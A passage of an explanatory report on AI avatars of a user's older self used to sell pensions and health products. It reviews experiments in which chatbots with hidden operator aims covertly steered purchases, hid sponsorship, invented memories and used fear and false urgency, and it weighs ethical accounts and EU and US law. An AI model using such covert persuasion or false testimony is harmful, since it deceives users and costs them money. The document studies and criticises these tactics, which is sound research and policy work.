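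The same reasoning applies to a health choice in which one option is better value. Suppose two pills contain the same drug in the same dose, and one costs five times as much. Someone who cares more about her health at 70 has more reason to take her pills regularly, but no more reason to pay for the expensive brand. An older self would have to persuade her that the expensive brand works better to get her to buy it.

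### When more weight on the future does harm

Even an honest portrait of a person's future self can do harm, because putting more weight on the future can hurt people if the saving plan in front of them is a bad one. For example, a borrower with credit-card debt might see the portrait next to a pension contribution, with no mention of the card, and pay into the pension. Paying off the card would help her future self more.

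A lack of emergency savings creates a similar problem. Suppose someone puts her only $1,000 into a pension that she can't touch until she is 60. A month later her car breaks down, and she has to borrow $1,000 for the repair at 25% a year. If she repays the loan after a year, she pays $250 in interest, while her pension has earned $50 at 5%. In the model, she underestimated c, because she counted the $1,000 of spending she gave up but not the loss of her protection against emergencies. A low w would have kept her from acting on that mistake.

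A higher w thus makes people act more strongly on the beliefs and options they already have. That helps a well-informed person with no expensive debt and some cash in the bank. Someone with a wrong or incomplete understanding of her finances may be better off if a conversation corrects it before she sees a portrait. An AI future self could also hold that conversation, by asking about debts and savings before mentioning retirement.

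### How researchers could test this

Researchers could give participants real money to invest and show them both funds with their fees. They would randomly assign people to see no older self, a silent aged portrait of themselves, an AI future self that praises the expensive fund, a stranger's avatar with the same script, or the script as plain text. They would then record what people bought, measure future self-continuity, and ask what each fund was likely to be worth after 30 years.

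If the model is right, the silent portrait should raise the total amount that people invest without increasing the expensive fund's share of it. The script should increase that share, mainly among people who come to believe that the expensive fund will earn more. If people put more into the expensive fund after hearing the script from their future self than from a stranger's avatar, their own face and voice would have made the false belief easier to accept. If the script worked equally well as plain text, the danger would come from the words, which any chatbot could deliver. The model would be wrong if the silent portrait alone moved people who understood the fees into the expensive fund.

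## How far can a chatbot with a hidden aim move money and health choices?

Ordinary chatbots given a hidden aim by their operator can already redirect people's purchases, even without an aged face or cloned voice. The evidence is good for cheap goods, fairly good for investment choices and weak for health products. None of the main experiments involved a large sum of money or a real medical decision.

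### From imaginary purchases to real ones

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people. In the half of the trial that concerned money, participants imagined being someone choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. Each choice had four options, one of which met the person's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget product with needless features, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the options, chatted with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

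The team told a neutral version of the chatbot to act in the user's interest. It gave a second version a secret target among the bad options, with 100 points for winning the user over to the target, 50 for any other bad option and none for the good one. Participants moved to a bad option in 61% of cases with the second version and 28% with the neutral one. They moved to the good option in 5% of cases with the second version and 32% with the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives different rates for the bad options, 62% and 36%, so the gap is either 33 or 26 percentage points.

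The effect is large, but nobody spent any money, and the needs and budgets belonged to an imaginary shopper. People may check a seller's claims more carefully when they have to pay.

In a later experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book, which they expected to receive. The catalogue held about 5,500 books at an average price of $7.40, and software secretly marked a random fifth of them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models.

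| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

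The last column is the average share of the books participants named as promoted that really were, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

The chatbots in the second and third rows had the same interface, so the gap of 34 percentage points between them (95% interval about 28 to 41) comes from the instruction to persuade. Without that instruction, replacing the search page with a chatbot made no reliable difference. The five models performed about equally well.

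The stakes were real but small. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and about two-thirds did, so most apparently valued it at less than a dollar. Participants who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But the rates would also match if participants hardly cared which book they got. Because the software chose which books to sponsor at random, the sponsored books were on average no worse than the rest. An investor who could lose $12,700 by choosing the wrong fund has more reason to compare her options.

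### Funds and food supplements

The largest experiments on money and health come from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who each considered a public policy, an investment or a health product. People in the investment experiments divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a riskier one. Those in the health experiments chose between two invented food supplements. One sleep supplement, for example, worked quickly but was more likely to leave the user groggy in the morning.

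Both versions of the chatbot secretly favoured one option. The team told one version to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one option, so the results measure only what the chatbot added to one-sided written information, and its total effect could be larger.

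In finance, both versions of the chatbot did better than the cards at getting people to switch funds or to favour their existing choice more strongly. Participants then received a bonus of about a dollar, which they could keep or invest in the mix of funds they had just chosen. The researchers said a market simulation might double or halve an invested bonus. People who had talked to a chatbot were more likely to invest. Participants learned only afterwards that the simulation was fictitious, so they chose as if the money were at risk.

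This outcome shows that people were willing to back their plan, not that the chatbot moved real money into the fund it favoured. The experiment also can't show how many people ended up with a worse investment, because neither fund was clearly the wrong choice.

The health results were weaker. The version with manipulative instructions got more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but the other version did not, and it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Neither version reliably increased the share of people who gave up part of their bonus for a trial supply or who asked to consult a health adviser.

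The weaker results in the health test do not show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made its conversation dull, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the team presented them as reviews from a focus group. A chatbot with weaker safeguards might be more effective. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test on Americans may be a poor guide to how customers elsewhere would respond.

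### How many people noticed

In open comments on Sabour and colleagues' financial chatbots, 13% of participants who had talked to the one with a secret target mentioned signs of a hidden aim, as did 29% of those whose chatbot also had a list of psychological tactics. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so others may have suspected a hidden aim without writing it down. Most participants in both groups still called their chatbot helpful (87% and 79%, compared with 98% for the neutral one).

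In the book experiment, only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without trying to hide it, and 15% did when it had instructions to be subtle. Those who noticed usually knew which books it was promoting, so the main difficulty was realising that it was promoting any at all. Akbulut and colleagues instead asked people how objective and knowledgeable the model seemed, which doesn't tell us how many suspected that it was serving someone else's interests.

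Hiding the aim reduced sales. The subtle chatbot's sales rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the chatbot that promoted books freely, largely because it tailored its praise less and described the other books more fully. Its rate was still 14 points higher than the neutral chatbot's. A company might accept the lower sales to avoid complaints.

The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, with an interval from no reduction to about 12 points. Readers can learn from a label that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot is finding fault with the others. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen the labels.

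Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which tested twelve language models, reports that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), defeated sponsored recommendations. But few people would think to do this while talking to their older self. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training to learn how such systems work. This cut by 42% the odds that an AI would later persuade them, which would lower a 50% chance to about 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = .045), so the true benefit could be much smaller.

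Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. Advertising is not the same as a hidden aim, but it gives companies that run chatbots a reason to care what users buy.

### Tactics, personal details and facts

Psychological tactics added little in these experiments. In Sabour's study, a chatbot given a list of tactics moved people to a bad financial option in 60% of cases, about the same as a chatbot given only a secret target. Each of those groups had fewer than 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But the much larger DeepMind study found something similar. In its policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies and the other version in 9%, yet the two were about equally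 persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people resented them or because the chatbot used them on people who were already resisting.

Facts and arguments seem to matter more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions and whether the models had personal details about the participant, then measured how far participants' opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

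A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, a bigger gain than from any of the other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth as much as the focus on facts. In the simplest method of personalisation, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, they trained models on these together with nine details such as age, gender and political party. No method added more than one point.

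The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between set-ups. Conversations with more claims also tended to contain more false ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. But a customer may still act on a false claim about fees, even if a different claim convinced her.

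Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Workers rarely revisit their pension contributions, so even a temporary change of mind could matter.

The experiments measured political opinions, though, and people may choose investment funds differently. The models without personal details could still adapt to what participants told them, so the 0.43 points are only the gain from adding a file of personal information to an ordinary conversation.

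Some research is more favourable to personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies with 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to the reader were more influential than generic ones. It also cites a 900-person experiment in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. But the experiment compared GPT-4 with a human as well as personal data with none, so this result can't show how much the data contributed.

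In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one of two experiments, while appeals tailored to someone unlike the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, and that personality or moral values may be a more useful basis than age and gender. Evidence was also scarce until recently, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

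The book experiment falls somewhere in between. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot tailored its praise of that book to them. But their choice was more strongly linked to two other tactics, adding warnings to the descriptions of other books and making those descriptions flat and unappealing. The models chose these tactics as they went along, so the links may partly reflect which participants were easy to persuade.

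### What this implies for an AI future self

An AI future self differs from other chatbots mainly in having the user's face, voice and life history. If Hackenburg's results carry over, adding these to a chatbot that already argues well might do little to help it sell a fund. A company would gain more by having the chatbot make many claims about returns and risks, which doesn't require the user's likeness.

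The two cases may not be directly comparable, because Hackenburg's models had people's opinions and demographics but no information about their low points or the people they loved, and were not presented as the person they were talking to. Adding these features might make personalisation more powerful, but it also creates more ways to get someone wrong. An older self who talks fondly about grandchildren to a woman who doesn't want children may persuade her less than a generic adviser would, just as the mismatched donation appeals were less persuasive than generic ones.

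Users also can't check invented memories. Hackenburg's team counted only checkable claims, so their results don't show whether a stream of invented memories would persuade users as well as a stream of facts.

An AI future self would be well suited to running down the alternatives. In the earlier example of two funds, a seller could convince the woman that the cheap fund would earn less than 3.7% a year before fees, without changing her opinion of the expensive one. Her AI future self might recall a friend who bought the cheap fund and had to work until 72.

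### The user's own face and voice as the salesperson

Researchers have tested advertisements that use the viewer's own likeness for more than a decade. *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2011) compared advertisements that showed the viewer using a product with ones that showed a stranger. Viewers who saw themselves liked the brand more and said they were more likely to buy it. In a later virtual reality experiment, people preferred the clothing brand that their virtual self wore. *Self-endorsed advertisements* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2014) reports that even a slight connection between the viewer and the virtual figure can increase persuasion. These studies measured attitudes and intentions, not purchases.

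An avatar that looks too much like the user may be less persuasive. In two studies by Arno De Caigny and Gudrun Roose, as summarised by the Advertising Research Foundation, people's intention to buy rose as an AI-generated face looked more like their own, peaked at about 57% similarity on the studies' measure, and then fell. The studies do not appear to have tested aged faces.

The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) reports that research led by Kimberly Hyun also found sales pitches more persuasive when the speaker's voice had a timbre like the listener's. The research drew on the television programme *Shark Tank* and four experiments with advertisements. None of the experiments used an exact copy of the listener's voice. Hyun told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that people might find it creepy if they realise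 a company is using a familiar voice to convince them.

*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, by Schanke, Burtch and Ray, reports the closest test of a cloned voice. Participants read a consent statement over the phone, and software cloned some of their voices. Each then decided whether to play a game with an AI partner that could either take money and leave them nothing, or roll a die that gave both players a five-in-six chance of a payoff. Before deciding, participants received either no message or one delivered in writing, in a default computer voice or in their own cloned voice. Most of the messages promised to roll the die. Participants trusted the partner most when it used their own voice.

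*Digital Lyrebirds*, the team's later journal article, reports the same effect and finds no evidence that telling people they were dealing with an AI weakened it. The effect was stronger when the audio was clearer. But the partner always kept its promise, so these experiments only tested trust in a partner that was reliable. The default voice in the earlier paper was male, so the clone may have done better with women partly because its voice was female. Cloning software can also make a voice sound warmer and more authoritative than the original. A clone of a stranger's voice would have been a fairer comparison.

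Other findings suggest that resembling the user may not make an AI more persuasive. Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* describes an experiment with 401 people, who resisted persuasion more when a voice assistant's personality was like their own. The researchers think people listened to it more carefully and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. *AI Twin* (2026) cites research on "doppelganger-phobia", a dislike of AI copies that seem to exploit or displace one's identity. The cloned voices in the exercise study by He and colleagues brought no reliable benefit.

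A moderate likeness probably makes people somewhat more trusting, and a very close one makes some of them uneasy. The extra trust may not lead to sales. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI future self, a stranger's avatar and a plain text chatbot using the same hidden aim and the same words. The book experiment had a hidden aim but no face or voice. The trust game used people's own voices, but its AI had no hidden aim. The life-paths trial had older selves but no sponsor, and it did not test the same advice from another messenger.

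Keeping the words the same across groups is hard because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Researchers could have one model write the replies for every group, with no information about how they would be delivered, and change only the face, the voice and the claim about who is speaking. The trial would also have to be large. If plain text led 40% of people to choose the promoted fund and their older self raised that to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to detect the difference reliably. The book experiment had about 400 per group, enough to detect a difference of 10 points. Researchers should also ask participants whether they suspected a sponsor, since an older self could be harder to recognise as a seller than plain text, even if it sold no more.

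## When is this influence manipulation, and what does the law forbid?

A firm can use avatars of its customers' older selves to sell a fund without waiting for such a trial. Whether the firm would be manipulating its customers is a separate question from how many would buy, and philosophers and lawmakers answer it in different ways. A single case illustrates the differences.

Marta is 45 and has €80,000 in a workplace pension that charges 0.3% a year. A pension firm invites her to talk to an AI avatar of herself at 75, so she uploads a photograph, records her voice and answers questions about her life, including its low points. The avatar speaks in an aged version of her voice. It tells her that it moved its pension to the firm at 45 and has never regretted it, and urges her to do the same. The firm's fund holds the same investments as her present one but charges 1.3% a year. If both earn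 5% a year before fees, Marta will have about €200,000 at 65 if she stays and €165,000 if she moves. She knows that she is talking to an AI simulation, but not that the firm instructed it to recommend the firm's own fund, or that this fund costs more.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several rival accounts and the counterexamples to each.

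Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly. They count an influence as covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. They open *Online Manipulation* (2019) with examples such as Facebook letting advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". The pension firm could target Marta in a similar way, using what she told it about her low points.

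Marta can hear every word the avatar says, as she couldn't with a subliminal message, but she can't see the firm's aim. The philosopher Radim Belohrad thinks a hidden aim makes influence manipulative. People who don't know what someone wants from them are less likely to examine what they hear.

But manipulation isn't always hidden. If the avatar begged Marta not to leave it poor, she would notice the guilt trip and might still give in. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. An older self could apply this kind of pressure well, because Marta can hardly deny that its welfare concerns her.

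A second group of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or corrupts reasoning. A literal reading of "bypasses" is too strict, since Marta thinks about the avatar's advice before she acts on it. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because that would include graphic smoking warnings, dressing up for a job interview and every silent aged portrait. Moti Gorin offers a narrower version, in which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The pension avatar fits this description if it would recommend the fund regardless of the fee or Marta's circumstances. A regulator could test this by giving the system invented customers for whom a transfer is plainly wrong and seeing whether its advice changes.

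In the trickery account, manipulators try to give people faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention. Robert Noggle, who proposed a version of it in 1996, counts a belief as faulty if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The avatar could produce all three faults in Marta. She may come to believe that the fund did well, think about a house by the sea instead of the fee, and feel relieved about a decision she hasn't made yet. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails.

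Supporters of the trickery account disagree about how to judge what is faulty. Noggle goes by what the influencer believes. If the firm's managers sincerely believe that their fund is worth its fee, they aren't manipulating Marta, however wrong they are. Jason Hanna goes by whether the reasons are in fact bad. The difference matters for AI because a firm could test thousands of scripts automatically and keep the ones that sell, without anyone reading them. Nobody at the firm would then have a view about whether the scripts were misleading. Noggle's version would excuse the firm, but an account on which manipulation can consist of not caring whether people get good reasons would not.

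### Changing the facts

The table shows how the accounts apply when one fact about Marta's case changes.

| Change | Hidden influence | Corrupted reasoning | Trickery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the firm hides its aim | Yes, the advice ignores her interests | Yes, she forms false beliefs |
| The firm discloses that it scripted the advice and earns more if she moves | Probably not | Yes, if the invented memories still sway her | Yes, if she still believes them |
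| The firm's fund is actually the cheaper one | Yes | Yes for Gorin, if the avatar would have praised a bad fund too | Partly, since her conclusion is right but her evidence is false |
| She also meets an older self who stayed | Yes, if the firm secretly favours one of them | Depends on what each tells her | Yes, if either misleads her about costs |

People are likely to disagree most about cases where the advice is good. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Marta would be richer, but she would have moved her money because her older self seemed content, not because the fee was lower. She would have learned nothing to protect her from a similar avatar that promoted a worse fund. Still, it's hard to see what she should be compensated for, and the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes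 significant harm or is likely to.

The definition matters more in medicine because many ethicists hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. An older self who recommends an operation distorts the risk more than either figure does, because every older self who describes having had the operation has survived it, however dangerous it is.

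### Memories of a life nobody has lived

If a retired neighbour tells Marta that she moved her pension and was glad she did, Marta gets some evidence. The neighbour may have been lucky, but she did make the transfer, and Marta can ask to see her statements. The avatar tells Marta the same thing as if from experience, but no transfer has taken place and the thirty years it claims to have lived through haven't happened. Critics can therefore argue that it gives false testimony, and that this is wrong even if the fund is good.

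Developers deliberately include such memories. The templates in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* included the phrase "I remember wondering if I had made the right choice at your age". In one example, the older self lists 15 published papers and tenure among its achievements. Exact details like these make a human witness more believable.

Defenders can reply that the avatar isn't giving testimony, because Marta knows that it is a simulation, just as readers know that a novel is invented. Both can still help people think. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their older-self avatars "simulations, not prophecies" and want people to treat them as prompts for reflection. That is a good answer for someone choosing between medicine and engineering, who needs to imagine each life.

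It works less well for Marta, because a sales pitch mixes fiction with claims about a real product. She may know that the avatar is fictional without knowing which of its statements are. The house by the sea is invented, but a remark that the fund always beat inflation sounds the same and might come from real data. The seller may also earn a commission if she invests, whereas a novelist usually earns nothing from readers' investments.

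The firm could keep the older self and drop the false memories. The avatar would say that if Marta moves €80,000 and the fund grows by 3.7% a year after fees, she will have about €165,000 at 65. Marta could check that claim and ask for the same projection for her present pension. Researchers could also measure how much the false memories influence people by presenting the same facts to some as a forecast and to others as a memory, then comparing how many moved their money. No published trial appears to have made this comparison.

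### A voice for the neglected future self

The defence of these avatars starts from Parfit's point that future selves have no vote. Marta's present wishes influence every decision she makes, and her 75-year-old self can't object. Advertisements and shops also encourage her to spend now. If Marta chooses to use an avatar that openly states its purpose, it may correct an existing bias.

Defenders of nudges similarly argue that every choice is framed in some way, so choosing the framing deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door as it closes. Likewise, the pressures already on Marta don't entitle the firm to add whatever pressure it likes.

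The defence supports showing an aged portrait, with its purpose disclosed, to someone who is setting a pension contribution, but it doesn't support the pitch to Marta, whose older self would get €35,000 less from the firm's fund. An avatar that represented her older self's interests would advise her to keep her money where it is.

Even for savings contributions, nobody knows how much correction is right. A firm that charges a percentage of people's savings earns more if they save too much than if they save the right amount.

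### Would the proposed safeguards protect Marta?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a career-advice app could give users more vivid future selves for jobs with its partner employers. Users would feel they were choosing freely, and the influence would be hard to detect because it came through their own face, voice and values. The team proposes that developers present more than one path by default, label the avatars as simulations, let users correct them, and treat them as conversation partners rather than advisers. Their experiment compared different numbers of avatars but did not test labels or correction.

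Balanced avatars suit a choice like medicine or engineering, where either life could turn out well and nobody can say which is better. In the trial, meeting both older selves was associated with more switching. But balance could mislead Marta, because two equally happy older selves would suggest that the two pensions are equally good, when one of them costs her €35,000. The firm would also decide which options to balance, and could show her two older selves who had each bought one of its own expensive funds.

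The team's suggested label, "This is one possible future, not a prediction", is true and useful, but it only addresses uncertainty, and Marta's main problem is the firm's conflict of interest. She could accept that the future is uncertain and still assume the advice was impartial.

If users could correct their avatars, Marta could fix one that mentions a husband she divorced years ago. But she couldn't correct a claim about how the fund performed between now and 2056, because she has nothing to check it against. Several corrections would also make the avatar resemble her more closely and tell the firm more about her, without making the advice more honest.

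A safeguard aimed at the conflict of interest might do more. For example, the firm could bar the avatar from recommending the firm's products, or show the €35,000 difference on screen whenever the avatar mentions a transfer.

### Do labels reduce persuasion?

No published trial appears to have compared an AI future self with and without an AI label, so the evidence comes from other settings. In the trust game, disclosing the use of AI did not detectably weaken the effect of cloned voices. Users of Future You felt closer to their future selves even though they knew they were talking to a simulation.

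The small drop in sponsored choices in the e-book experiment suggests that a label revealing a sponsor may do slightly more. Marta might take such a label more seriously with €80,000 at stake than when choosing a book, but nobody has tested this.

Labels therefore seem to leave most of the persuasion in place. They can still help people who would refuse to deal with a sponsored avatar, and they are easy for regulators to check. But a label doesn't show that the people who kept talking made a free and informed decision.

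### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and so cause significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines list four conditions for the article to apply and require a plausible causal link between them.

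| Condition | Marta's case | Difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | The firm uses the avatar with customers | Easy |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | It invents memories and conceals the firm's aim | Moderate, if the regulator obtains the firm's instructions to the avatar |
| The techniques materially distort behaviour | Marta moves a pension that she would otherwise have kept | Hard |
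| The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | She stands to lose about €35,000 by 65 | Moderate |
| The technique, the decision and the harm are causally linked | She moved because of what the avatar told her | Hard for one customer, easier for thousands |

The regulator would not have to prove that the firm intended its technique to deceive anyone. The Commission excuses misleading statements that result from a model's hallucinations if the company has warned users about them, but that would be a weak defence here because the firm's instructions produce false memories by design.

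Distortion is harder to prove because the Commission treats emotional appeals as lawful persuasion if the system is transparent and gives accurate information. An aged portrait beside the correct fees should therefore be legal. The Commission borrows its test from EU consumer law, which requires only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. Published research on AI future selves would not settle whether an avatar does this, because the effect of a single avatar in the life-paths trial could have been due to chance. The firm's own sales tests would be better evidence. The regulator would have a much stronger case if, for example, 12% of customers moved their pensions after talking to the avatar and 4% did after reading the same facts on a web page.

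The firm could also dispute the harm, because Marta can move her money back. In the first year the higher fee costs her about €800, which an authority might not consider significant. But the Commission takes account of cumulative effects and the number of people affected, and few workers revisit a pension decision. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the prohibited practices include designs that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments", which would seem to cover moving an entire pension.

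Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Marta, an employed 45-year-old in good health, does not obviously belong to any of these groups, and being easily swayed by one's own older face is not a listed vulnerability. The article is more likely to apply if the firm targets 80-year-olds or people in debt. The Commission's examples include deceptive personalised offers aimed at older people, and a therapy chatbot that leads people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

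According to the Future of Privacy Forum, authorities have been able since 2 August 2025 to fine firms that break either rule up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since extended Article 5 to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but that change doesn't affect Marta's case.

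### Labels, faces and voices under EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act contains separate transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make clear that meeting these duties does not make a system lawful. The firm could therefore label its avatar as Article 50 requires and still break Article 5.

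**AI disclosure.** People must know that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, and rules it out for systems open to members of the public who may be vulnerable. The firm therefore may not be able to rely on the exception, even though Marta supplied the photograph herself. The Commission also expects repeated reminders in riskier settings such as financial and health advice.

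In its guidelines, the Commission also says that AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as concluding contracts, must disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If the avatar can arrange the transfer, it should therefore tell Marta that it acts for the firm. This part of the guidelines would help her most, but it could be challenged because Article 50 itself only requires people to know that they are dealing with AI, the guidelines aren't binding, and an avatar that only talks may not count as an agent.

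Developers must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a way that software can detect but Marta would not notice. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

A business must visibly or audibly label any deepfake it uses. The Commission says deepfakes can include cloned voices and realistic depictions of people who could plausibly exist, which would seem to cover the avatar of Marta at 75. But a deepfake must also falsely appear authentic or truthful, and Marta knows that nobody has filmed her at that age. The Commission treats truthfulness separately, as factual accuracy, so an avatar that everyone recognises as synthetic might still be a deepfake if it misstates the fund's record. A cautious firm would add the label. It could not rely on the lighter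 rules for fiction, because they exclude purely commercial content.

If the system works out from Marta's voice or face that she is anxious about money, Article 50 requires the firm to tell her that it is reading her emotions, but not to tell her why.

For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Systems developed and used only for scientific research are exempt, so a university could run the trial of two funds without these labels, though it would still have to follow research ethics. A firm that tested its avatar on real customers could not use that exemption.

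The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, because Marta's face, voice and life story are personal data. The firm needs a legal basis for using them and must tell her what it will use them for. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when it is used to identify a person uniquely, so cloning a voice just to make an avatar speak may fall outside that rule. Anything Marta reveals about her health does get special protection. The firm must also use her data fairly, which the Future of Privacy Forum explains as avoiding uses that are misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably detrimental. The firm would struggle to defend using a voice recording made for a retirement-planning exercise to sell her a more expensive fund.

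A regulator could make this argument without proving that the avatar changed Marta's mind or caused significant harm. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading people about a product's main characteristics, including by leaving out information. Showing that the firm misled Marta about the fee would probably be easier than showing that its avatar manipulated her.

### Duties to clients and chatbot laws in the United States

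In American law, the case would mainly concern the firm's duties to its customer. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interpreted it in 2019, requires an investment adviser to give advice in the client's best interest and to disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has imposed similar duties on brokers who make recommendations to ordinary investors, including a duty to consider costs.

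The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely the SEC is to consider it a recommendation. An avatar that has Marta's face and life history and urges her to make a particular transfer is very closely tailored, so the firm would have difficulty arguing that it only told a story and recommended nothing. The firm would then have to explain how paying a percentage point more for the same investments was in her best interest. Disclosing the conflict would not be enough, and nobody would need to prove that the avatar was manipulative.

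Workplace pensions come under a 1974 law called ERISA. Under a 1975 rule, people who give advice are generally fiduciaries, who must act in the saver's interest, only if they advise regularly, so a single conversation about a transfer may not create that duty. The Department of Labor issued a broader rule in 2024, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect.

Deception law applies even without an advisory relationship. In its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if no one intended to mislead them. Concealing the higher fee would probably meet this test, though other regulators would often handle the case because the FTC has limited powers over banks and insurers.

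The invented memories are a harder case. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned testimonials from customers who don't exist or never used the product. Marta's older self seems to fit that description, but the rule covers only messages that consumers are likely to take as a real customer's experience. Marta knows that her older self is a simulation, so the argument that its memories are false testimony may fail legally even if it holds ethically.

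State chatbot laws would give Marta little help. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but a firm that discloses the bot isn't liable. Utah requires some licensed professionals to disclose AI when it collects sensitive data and gives personal financial or medical advice. New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026 have also required AI compan services to remind users that the companion isn't human and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide. California's companion law exempts bots that only provide customer service. A pension avatar would probably fall outside both companion laws unless it maintained a personal relationship with her over time. These state laws focus on whether people know they are talking to a machine, not on who pays for its advice, and Marta already knows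 her avatar is a machine.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

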